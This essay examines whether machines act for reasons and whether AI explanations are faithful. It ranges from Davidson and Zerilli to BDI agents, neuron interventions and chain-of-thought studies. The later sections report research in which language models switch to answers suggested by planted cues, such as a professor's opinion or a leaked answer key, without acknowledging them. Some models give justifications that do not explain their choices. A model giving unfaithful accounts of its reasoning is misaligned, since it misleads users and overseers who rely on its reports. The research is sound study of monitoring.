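Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird point out that words such as "allow" can mean either giving permission or making something physically possible. If the software refuses to start after dark without the operator's permission, the permission made the evening trip possible. If the permission is only a sentence in a policy document, the car might have gone out without it. Similarly, telling a software agent not to delete files is different from taking away the tool it would use to delete them.

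The labels change with the comparison, but they can still be useful for safety because they aren't arbitrary. Once people agree on a set of cases, anyone can count them and get the same answer. If a manufacturer says the packages caused the collision and a regulator says the missing brake did, each may be right about a different set. They can settle that part of the dispute by saying which cases they are comparing.

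The choice of cases should depend on what the explanation is for. Cheng and Novick argue that people use a focal set because it helps them predict. A forester may be able to use lightning, but not the presence of oxygen, to predict when the next fire will start. Similarly, the manufacturer can use the packages to predict which encounters are dangerous for its present fleet.

Preventing accidents often means changing something that has been constant. Retraining the classifier to recognise people with packages would have prevented all 40 collisions in the invented records, and so would fitting backup brakes. But backup brakes would also protect pedestrians when the car failed to brake for some other reason, such as a wiring fault. The manufacturer could not learn this from its own 1,000 encounters, because no car in the records had a backup brake. It would need another company's records or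 an experiment.

Calling a factor an enabling condition can do harm if people take it to mean that the factor matters less. The students in the legal experiments gave enablers shorter sentences and smaller fines, so a company can benefit from choosing a comparison in which its own decisions stay fixed and therefore count as enabling conditions. The choice of comparison doesn't change whether a backup brake would have prevented the collision.

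An investigator can guard against this by listing the constant conditions as well as the varying ones. The list will be long, and Cheng and Novick's method doesn't rank it. Gravity and the lack of a backup brake were both constant in the manufacturer's records and necessary for the collision. The missing brake deserves more attention because someone could have fitted one.

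## Can an artificial system act for reasons?

The cost comparison helped cause the car's decision to continue, but calling it the car's reason implies that, from the car's point of view, something counted in favour of continuing. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine has a point of view in this sense, and about how much of one it would need to act for a reason.

### Normative and motivating reasons

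The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly defines a normative reason as one that favours an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. Othello had a motivating reason to kill Desdemona but no normative reason. The two kinds often coincide, as when someone leaves a building because it is on fire.

A person's reason for acting can fail to be a good reason because they are wrong about the facts or about what the facts support. Singh's *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* gives an example of each. Alice takes an allergy medication because she wrongly believes that she is having an allergic reaction. A real reaction would have been a good reason to take it. Koah meets a mountain lion on a hike and decides to fight it because he knows that mountain lions are dangerous. His belief is true, but the danger is not a good reason to fight.

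A false belief can give someone a motivating reason because people act on what they believe about the world. Alice would have swallowed the same pill for the same reason if the reaction had been real. Singh supports this with a thought experiment about an evil demon who deceives someone about nearly everything. If the victim has the same experiences as someone whose beliefs are true, and thinks in the same way, the two seem to act for the same reasons.

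If software can act for reasons at all, an AI agent that deletes files because its records wrongly list them as duplicates is in Alice's position.

*Reasons for Action* and similar works also mention explanatory reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes the philosopher Maria Alvarez's example of John, who punches Peter after finding out that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his motivating reason was the betrayal itself, which is a fact about Peter. Similarly, "the classifier gave a score of 0.001" is a fact about the car's software. If the car had a motivating reason, it was about the road, namely that the object ahead was very unlikely to be a person and another car was close behind.

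### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Before 1963 many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On the older view, this explanation does not cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling. One argument was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a decision to do something is connected in meaning to doing it. Another was that causes work through laws, and no law connects deciding to propose with kneeling.

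Donald Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* overturned this consensus. He took a reason to consist of a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, and a belief that the action would serve it. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. The desire and the belief show why the action made sense to her, but Davidson argued that this isn't enough to explain why she did it.

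Suppose a driver slows down outside a school. She knows children may run into the road, and she has also noticed a police car. Both give her a reason to slow down, but she may have slowed only because of the police. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports Davidson's view that only causation can account for the difference between the many reasons we have and the one on which we acted. The difference matters because a driver who slows only for the police won't slow down when they aren't there.

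Davidson also answered the older arguments. Whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording alone, yet something did cause the fire. We can also know that a stone broke a window without being able to state the law involved, and the law behind an action might be about neurons instead of desires.

His opponents can still resist the argument from cases like the driver's. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a causal theorist has to add that some reasons move us more strongly than others, and someone who denies that reasons are causes can say the same. His opponents would then need an account of strength that doesn't rely on causes. Such an account is hard to imagine for software, since the obvious way to measure a consideration's strength is to remove it and see what changes.

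Davidson's distinction also applies to the car. If a wiring fault had kept it going whatever the planner chose, the log would still contain a sensible reason for continuing, but that reason would not explain why the car continued.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

In 1973 Davidson described a case that causes trouble for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Causal theorists reply that a reason must cause the action "in the right way", but they have found it hard to say what the right way is.

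Software can have deviant chains too. Suppose the car's planner chose to continue, but logging this choice froze the software before it sent any command. The car kept moving because it received no command to brake. If the score had been 0.6, the planner would have braked and the car would have stopped. The cost comparison therefore favoured continuing and also caused the car to continue. The comparison passes Woodward's test, but the car did not continue on the basis of it. An engineer would need to know this, because a frozen planner would also keep the car moving a second later, when a clearer view might have raised the score above 0.002.

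The right way is easier to specify for this planner than for the climber. The comparison must select a command, and that command must reach the brakes or the wheels. An engineer with the code and the logs can check each step.

### Explaining an action by making it intelligible

Other philosophers think that a reason explanation, unlike a causal one, has the job of making an action intelligible by showing what the agent saw in it. *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag, 2024) discusses several of them. Jonathan Dancy writes that explaining an action should reveal "the light in which the action was done". Arthur Collins considers a man who takes the ferry because the bridge is closed. The man is thinking about the bridge, not putting forward a theory about his own mental states. On this view, his reason is that the bridge is closed. He must believe this, but some philosophers treat his belief as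 only an enabling condition of the explanation.

Freitag disagrees. When Mary says "I go to London because John is there", she is thinking about John, but in Freitag's view she is expressing a belief, and that belief is her reason. He contrasts this with Mary saying that she is going because her "XYZ-neurons" have fired, which has the same grammar but gives a cause rather than her reason.

Whether reasons are mental states and whether they are causes are separate questions, but both affect what a machine would need in order to act for reasons. On Davidson's view, it would need states that work like beliefs and desires and that cause its behaviour in the right way. If reason explanations instead show an action in a favourable light, the machine would need a perspective from which the action looks worth doing. A complete causal record of a neural network might not show whether it has such a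 perspective.

### Zerilli on beliefs and desires

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli tries to avoid the question of whether an artificial system can act for reasons. He relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. If we assume it wants to win and knows the rules, we can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to make one of the best few. Calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits would be more accurate but far too slow.

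Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for assessing whether a decision was justified if it is framed in terms of belief and desire, or something similarly brief, and tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation tracks behaviour if people can use it to predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, even for new inputs. He claims that something in machines can play the role that beliefs play when we interpret people, not that machines literally have beliefs.

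One of Zerilli's examples is a neural network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend. Its "beliefs" are those facts and whatever generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it learned that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk. We could then predict that it would classify a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence scoring 7 as low-risk. Its "desires" amount to little more than assigning a score, and Zerilli concedes that they are "somewhat trivial" beside its beliefs.

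An explanation in this form can expose a bad decision. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it learned to rely on snow because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. Zerilli translates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. The classifier's mistake resembles Koah's, since the snow is in the picture but doesn't support the label.

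Zerilli also appeals to fairness between people and machines. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, not for scans of their brains. He sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that takes an official's place. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people who give reasons tend to regulate their later conduct to fit what they said. A parole officer who says she refused release because of a violent offence is under some pressure to treat the next violent offender the same way. A separate program that explains a classifier's output puts no such pressure on the classifier.

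For safety, the larger weakness is judging an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour. In the invented records of 1,000 evening encounters, the car braked for the pedestrian in 960 and hit the pedestrian in the other 40. The explanation "It brakes because it wants to avoid hitting people" therefore predicts the car's behaviour correctly 96% of the time, but it is wrong about the 40 collisions, which are the cases an investigator wants to understand.

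An explanation can also predict a system's outputs well while citing something the system never used. Zerilli imagines a model that receives a prisoner's age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. Its value is as a warning about discrimination, but race was not a consideration in the model's assessment. He accepts that engineers need deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, which covers much of accident investigation.

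### The manager who cannot see the system's reasons

A person who has to act on a machine's advice needs more than a prediction of what it will advise. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes Herbert, a human resources manager who makes the final decision on an important hire. A recommendation system gives him its top three candidates. One applicant, April, is in the system's top ten but not its top three, although Herbert had already put her in his own top three.

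Herbert has good but not conclusive reasons for favouring April. She has more relevant experience than most applicants, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. An independent organisation has accredited the system as reliable, but he knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases. He can't tell which of these is true:

- The system is biased against April, who is a Black woman, and Herbert is right about her.
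- The system has noticed something he missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

Whichever way Herbert decides, his choice is arbitrary because he can't compare his reasons with the system's. He doesn't know whether he is wronging April by rejecting her or harming the company by keeping her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision under either description. Comparing his track record with the system's might sometimes help, but the two may be equally good, and it is hard to establish how often anyone has picked the best applicant. If he followed the system only when it agreed with him, the company would gain nothing from having it.

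Baum and colleagues therefore want the system to give its motivating reasons. They use the term functionally, for information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and do not require the system to be aware of anything. Since the information may be wrong, the system can have false motivating reasons, just as someone may eat spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron.

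From those reasons, Herbert could find out whether he and the system disagree about fact or about relation. In a disagreement of fact, which corresponds to Alice's kind of mistake, they represent the world differently, for example because one of them has the wrong figure for April's work experience. In a disagreement of relation, which corresponds to Koah's, they represent the facts the same way but differ over what the facts support or how strongly.

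A fact may also stop another fact from being a reason. Baum and colleagues call such a fact a disabler. In their example, the disabler is the fact that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university.

| Fact | How the system treats it | How Herbert treats it |
|---|---|---|
| April studied at Yale | No longer a reason to hire her, because of the bribe | No longer a reason to hire her, because of the bribe |
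| Her mother bribed Yale | A reason against hiring her, as a sign of poor moral integrity | A reason for hiring her, as a sign of rich and well-connected parents |

A counterfactual explanation would tell Herbert that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Baum and colleagues point out that he still couldn't tell whether the bribe counted against her, disabled the reason that Yale provided, or did both. This is a good objection to giving him only one counterfactual, but a few more would answer it. If the bribe would still lower her rank without Yale on her record, it counts against her independently. If it would make no difference, it only disabled the reason that Yale provided.

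Herbert can therefore get what he needs from causal experiments if they show which way each fact counted and how the facts interacted. He does not need to know whether the system has reasons in the sense a colleague does. Getting this information out of a neural network is harder, and Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants. Strictly speaking, the reasons would then belong to the simpler system.

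### Graff's reply

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that Zerilli is mistaken, as are Baum and colleagues. He considers the two main families of views about reason explanations and concludes that neither applies to black-box models and the methods used to explain them.

Causal or dispositional accounts explain an action by states that cause it or dispose the agent towards it. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the agent takes it to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. A wet road makes a car more likely to skid without counting in favour of skidding. Snow in a photograph can similarly raise a classifier's score for "wolf", and defenders of machine reasons have to explain what more is involved in the classifier's case.

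Baum and colleagues can answer that a system in which one fact disables another has a structure that a wet road lacks. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) goes further and interprets individual neurons as giving reasons for or against propositions. It reports that intervening on a network according to these reasons changes its behaviour as expected. This is evidence that each neuron causally affects the output in a particular direction. Graff could accept all of this and still deny that the network takes anything to be a reason.

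On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought something mattered. This assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. If a recruiter says she rejected April for lack of experience, we can ask why the job needs experience and whether running a charity would count. We can't answer either question from a list of weighted features. This argument is especially strong against Zerilli, because he admits that his classifier's desires are thin.

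Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for explainable AI, and that talk of reasons could create false expectations and possibly over-reliance. Herbert, for example, might hear that the system ranked April lower "because she has less experience" and assume that, like a colleague, it had made allowances for two years she spent caring for a parent. The warning is plausible, but Graff argues for it without experimental evidence. Researchers could test it by giving managers the same information worded either as causes or as reasons, and counting how often each group followed bad recommendations.

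Graff takes a broader position in his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*. He argues that current and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared human practices that give our words their meaning. He allows that systems in limited domains might still respond properly to morally important features of a situation.

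The defenders have also strengthened their claim. At Utrecht University's workshop on artificial moral agents in March 2026, Eva Schmidt presented joint work with Baum and Timo Speith arguing that explanations citing an AI system's reasons can faithfully describe what drives its outputs. *The Reasons of AI Systems* argues from the usefulness of AI systems, which people adopt because they perform well. The 2022 paper suggests how the argument might continue: a system that works well across many situations must be responding to facts that really are normative reasons.

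That step needs more support. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, which is a good reason to leave a building, but few people would say that the alarm sounds for that reason. The defenders could require a system to weigh considerations against one another, which an alarm doesn't do. They can also accept that machines differ from people in other ways. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) suggests, for example, that current AI systems plausibly lack the human power either to do something or to refrain. A fragile glass also lacks this power, since it simply breaks when something strikes it.

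### Trying the arguments on three systems

The car's classifier does not choose actions, so at most it has reasons for a judgement about what is ahead. The packages lowered its pedestrian score, perhaps because the network treats box-like shapes as evidence against a person. Alternatively, the packages may only have hidden the arms and legs that the network would have treated as evidence of a person, in which case they caused the low score but were not a reason for it. An engineer could investigate by placing the packages next to a fully visible pedestrian and checking whether the pedestrian's score falls.

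The functional account therefore draws a distinction that engineers can test and that would affect how they retrained the network, but it doesn't answer Graff. If we ask why a box should count against a person, the only available answer is that the two rarely appeared together in the training images. That explains how the classifier came to respond as it does, but not what about the box it took as a reason. Saying that a classifier "believed the box was evidence" gives an engineer no information beyond what a careful causal explanation would include.

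The car's planner gives the defenders a better case. It stores a probability that the object is a person and a penalty for each outcome, and these can be used to predict exactly when the car will brake. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the possible person is a reason to brake with a weight of 1, and the following car is a reason against braking with a weight of 2. If the software and wiring are working, the comparison of these weights also causes the decision in the right way.

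Miller classifies "the planner chose this action because it had lower cost" as causal history of reasons rather than a reason, because a tendency to minimise cost is like a personality trait, and other planners might minimise risk or regret instead. This is a fair objection to that wording, since "continuing cost less" gives only the result of the planner's weighing. "Another car was close behind" is a better reason explanation because it names something the planner weighed.

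Graff's argument about black boxes does not apply directly to such a planner, whose concerns are easy to recognise. But only the designers can explain why hitting a person should be weighted 500 times as heavily as braking hard. The software would run in the same way if the 2 stood for tyre wear. The planner makes an assessment, which is enough for a reason explanation in the sense used here, but the concerns behind that assessment belong to the people who chose the numbers.

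A language-model agent can at least produce answers to such questions. Suppose a user asks one to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder of photographs, wrongly stating that they are duplicates. When asked why it would matter if they were duplicates, it replies that deleting a duplicate loses nothing. A classifier's list of features could not provide this kind of answer. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that simply asking language models to explain their decisions can produce misleading answers.

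Some philosophers ask for more than accuracy. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, judges a language model by Robert Brandom's standard, under which giving a reason means taking on commitments that one must repair or withdraw when they conflict. The agent has committed itself to deleting only duplicates. If it apologises for deleting the photographs and then deletes another folder that it has just identified as unique, it fails that standard. Meeting the standard would not convince everyone, since Jan Broersen argues that language models generate behaviour without any deliberative agency.

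An investigator can make progress without settling this question. Suppose the agent's records wrongly listed the photographs as duplicates. The investigator can correct the entry and run the task several times, since the agent's choices may vary. If the agent deletes the photographs just as often, the entry made no difference, and the stated reason is probably not why it deleted them. If it now keeps them, the false entry played the same role as Alice's false belief, and the repair should start with the records.

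## Are the reasons a system gives the ones that moved it?

If an AI agent deletes photographs and says they were duplicates, its explanation is faithful only if that reason actually determined the decision. How to check this depends on where the stated reason came from. A BDI agent stores its reasons explicitly, so another program can look them up. A neural network stores only numbers, so researchers have to work out which of them act like reasons. A language model writes its own explanations by the same process as the rest of its text.

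| System | What the explainer reads | What the explanation reports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | Stored goals, beliefs and plans, or a log of them | The goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action | Compare it with the log, or change a belief and rerun the agent |
| Neural network | Activations on many inputs | How strongly each neuron supports a statement such as "a person is ahead" | Change those activations and see whether the output changes as expected |
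| Language model | The text the model writes | Whatever considerations the text mentions | Change the prompt and see whether the answer changes as the text implies |

### Building an explanation from a goal tree

A BDI agent's program breaks each goal into smaller goals and eventually into actions, forming a goal tree. In the example from *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022), Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee and has three ways to get it.

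| Option | Available if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | Jo can get a staff card | Bad | Free |
| Pod machine in Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Suppose Jo goes to the shop on a day when Ann is out but a staff card is available. The explanation program works through the tree and collects three facts about the choice:

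1. Jo had money, which made the shop possible.
2. Ann was not in her office, which ruled out the pod machine.
3. Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, which was the only other option left.

The program can add the goal the action served, a later step it prepared for, and any option Jo had already tried without success.

A BDI version of the car's planner would have two plans for an object ahead, continuing and braking. Its explanation would cite its beliefs that the object was very unlikely to be a person and that another car was close behind, and its preference for an expected cost of 1 over a cost of 2. The explanation would leave out the packages because the planner has no belief about them.

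### Which reasons people want to hear

The first explainable BDI agents gave much shorter answers. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) describes agents for training exercises, in which trainees learn more if they understand why the virtual characters act as they do. According to a review, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the method selects beliefs and goals from a log of the agent's behaviour. An explanation might be that a boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was.

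*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared three rules for choosing what to report: the nearest goal above the action in the goal tree, the belief that enabled the action, or the next goal or action. Thirty people, ten for each rule, rated explanations of 11 steps in cooking pancakes. Explanations that cited the goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best rule depended on the step, and every step seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. Ten people per rule is very few, though *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

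The main later addition was valuings, which Winikoff and Sidorenko's group took from Malle's work on human explanations. A valuing is a reason that expresses a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. In a survey about the coffee example, 109 people ranked five explanations of the same choice. The two highest-ranked explanations both contained valuings, and one also contained beliefs. Harbers's form, a goal plus the belief that enabled the action, ranked lower. In a second survey, about a software personal assistant, valuings were the component most strongly associated with a high ranking.

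Valuings also matter for safety. "The object was unlikely to be a person, and a car was close behind" does not explain why a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone was acceptable. That depends on the costs of 1,000 and 2, which are the car's nearest equivalent to valuings and which engineers can change.

None of these surveys tested faithfulness. Participants ranked or rated sentences about simple scenarios, and they might have judged a false explanation just as favorably if it included a valuing.

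### Explaining what the agent actually did

An explanation derived from an agent's design may describe what the agent was meant to do instead of what it did. It can also be ambiguous when the agent runs the same plan many times. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026) therefore start from an execution trace, a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs, the plans it adopted and the steps it took. The explanation gives the time at which each goal, belief or preference contributed.

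The test case is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When someone asks why it picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer returns eight factors, five of them goals nested inside one another. The two most useful factors are that the robot believed there was garbage at its location and that its alternative plan applied only where there was no garbage. If someone asks about an action that isn't in the trace, the explainer gives no reasons.

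The robot is programmed in Jason, which selects the first plan in a list whose conditions hold. Saying that the robot preferred this plan would be misleading, because it never compared the plans. AgentSpeaX therefore reports a preference only if the trace contains separate information about one. A car programmed this way might continue only because a programmer had listed continuing above braking, and an engineer would need to know that.

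The system is still a prototype. The researchers translated the robot's trace by hand for the demonstration and leave actions with random outcomes to future work. They argue that gaps in the trace can make an explanation vaguer or add unnecessary factors, but cannot make it incorrect. An investigator might be more concerned about unnecessary factors, because a factor that made no difference to the action did not help determine it.

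A trace also covers only events inside the program, so a trace of the car's planner would not reveal a wiring fault. It would not explain the low score either.

### Looking for reasons inside a network

The low score came from a neural network, which has no list of beliefs to look up. Hornischer and Leitgeb treat each neuron as a possible reason for or against statements about the input. They choose a set of situations, such as labelled photographs, run the network on each one, and record the neuron's activation. The list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector.

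To find out how strongly the neuron supports a statement, they treat the vector as evidence that changes the probability of each situation:

new probability of a situation ∝ old probability × e^(activation)

strength of support = ½ × ln(new odds of the statement ÷ old odds of the statement)

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength means that the neuron supports the statement, and a negative strength means that the neuron counts against it.

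For an invented neuron in the car's classifier, suppose the engineers choose four situations and start by treating them as equally likely.

| Situation | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|
| Person carrying nothing | 1 |
| Person half hidden by packages | −1 |
| Empty carton | −1 |
| Clear road | −1 |

The neuron raises the odds of "a person is ahead" from 1 to 4.19, so it supports that statement with a strength of 0.72. It lowers the odds of "a person with packages is ahead" from 0.33 to 0.11, a strength of −0.57. One neuron can therefore be a reason for one statement and against another. The engineers would find the negative strength only if they included people with packages among the situations.

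The calculation is fast because it needs no extra training, but it measures only which activations occur in which situations. A neuron could have a high strength for "person" without affecting the classifier's output. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore test their interpretation by intervening on the neurons.

Their first test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. They calculated the vectors from 1,024 images. For each digit, they then pushed the activations of the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it far from their normal values. After this change, the network no longer recognised the digit in any test image, except when the digit was 1. Making the network report a particular digit that wasn't there was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

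They also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on excerpts from film reviews. They altered the five neurons in its last layer that most strongly supported "positive" and the five that counted most strongly against it. This changed the model's answer from positive to negative in 97.9% of the reviews it had correctly classified as positive. The equivalent change in the other direction worked in 98.6% of cases.

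These results are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the output, but weaker evidence that they act as reasons in normal use. The interventions set activations to an average value minus three to seven times the current one, which may produce the kind of unnatural state that Grant and colleagues warned about. The choice of neurons matters only if equally large changes to other neurons have less effect. Because the last layer feeds directly into the output, neurons there may show what the model is about to answer without showing why.

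The method may still be useful. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a digit-recognition network to strengthen the support that its output neurons gave to the correct digits. Under heavy noise designed to cause errors, the network was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a network without this training.

### Reasons in the logical sense

Some computer scientists use "reason" in a quite different sense, to mean a set of facts about an input that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the input is. To find these reasons, they convert the classifier into a logical circuit that gives the same output as the classifier for every input.

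With the simplified numbers used earlier, the car continues if and only if the pedestrian carries packages and another car follows closely. Together, these two facts are the logical reason it continued. If neither had been present, the car would have braked, and each absence alone would have been a sufficient reason for braking.

*Explaining with Reasons* (Hill and Poggiolesi, 2025) connects this work to a philosophical tradition, from Aristotle to Bolzano and Frege, in which an explanation gives the reasons why its conclusion is true. The paper shows that methods from the logic of proofs produce the same reasons for a classifier's decisions as a theory that Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth published in 2023.

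If the circuit matches the classifier, a logical reason describes exactly how the output depends on the input, but the system may not have considered that reason in its assessment. The packages are part of the logical reason for continuing, although the planner has no term for them. So "the reason the car continued was the packages" is true in the logician's sense but false as a report of what the planner weighed. A company that publishes "the system's reasons" should specify whether it means logical reasons or the considerations the system weighed.

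### Planting a cue in the prompt

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test whether it is one by planting a cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
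3. If the model switches to C, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue.

If the reasoning argues for C entirely from chemistry and leaves out the professor, it has omitted something that made the difference.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as suggested answers systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful passages of reasoning were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement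 soon levelled off.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written cue suggested. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share had little to do with a model's size, but it varied with the cue and with the method used to judge the reasoning. One method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

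| Cue | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
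| All cues | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The difference for the professor cue is probably the most informative. Almost all the passages contained words such as "professor", but the single judge thought that only about half treated the professor's opinion as grounds for the answer. A passage might mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A faithful explanation therefore has to describe a consideration's role correctly as well as mention it.

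Users who read only the final answer often miss what changed it. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, though some of the gap may exist simply because final answers are short.

The higher figures in 2026 don't show that models have become more honest. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in the 2025 study, and he attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Chance can also affect the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models' answers and explanations can vary from run to run, so researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Young compared one run with the cue to one without it, so some answers may have changed for reasons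 unrelated to the cue.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cues toward wrong answers on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They partly corrected for cases where a model would have chosen the wrong answer anyway by subtracting how often it did so without a cue. All eleven followed a simple cue more often than chance would explain. After the correction, the share of questions on which a model followed the cue without acknowledging it ranged from 3% to 38%, with GPT-5.5 the highest.

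### When the answer comes before the reasoning

The omissions may occur because the model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on activations recorded before a model had written a word. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a planted cue, and they were as accurate as another language model that read the entire chain of thought. Information about the cue's influence is therefore present early, but the later reasoning may still affect the answer.

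The later reasoning sometimes does matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and a study in which models often kept writing long after settling on an answer. A model that multiplies two long numbers step by step may depend on what it has written, but one that already has the answer can write almost anything.

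Researchers want to detect unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue, since real prompts don't contain one. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity in each layer of the network into words as the model writes. They then train a classifier to recognise patterns that go with unfaithful reasoning. If this method works widely, it could show where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

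### A good justification can be a bad explanation

Sometimes a system gives a respectable reason that didn't determine its choice. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

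The principle is a defensible justification, since many people think it is worse to cause deaths by acting than by not acting. But it supports staying on course in both versions, so it can't explain why the model's choice changed. Mayne and colleagues ran each version only once, so this pair could be a fluke, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Despite such cases, they found that models' explanations of their own answers are useful for predicting what the models will do. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then asked about similar patients. Five other language models tried to predict the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

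gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them.

Most of the gain doesn't seem to require a model to have special knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. An explanation can therefore help people predict a system by describing how models generally approach such questions, even if it doesn't report how that system reached its answer. The small advantage of a model's own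 explanations suggests that models have some self-knowledge.

That may be good enough for someone who wants to know roughly how a model treats patients with chest pain. It is less useful after an accident, for the same reason that "it brakes because it wants to avoid hitting people" did not help explain the 40 collisions.

### Testing explanations of ordinary behaviour

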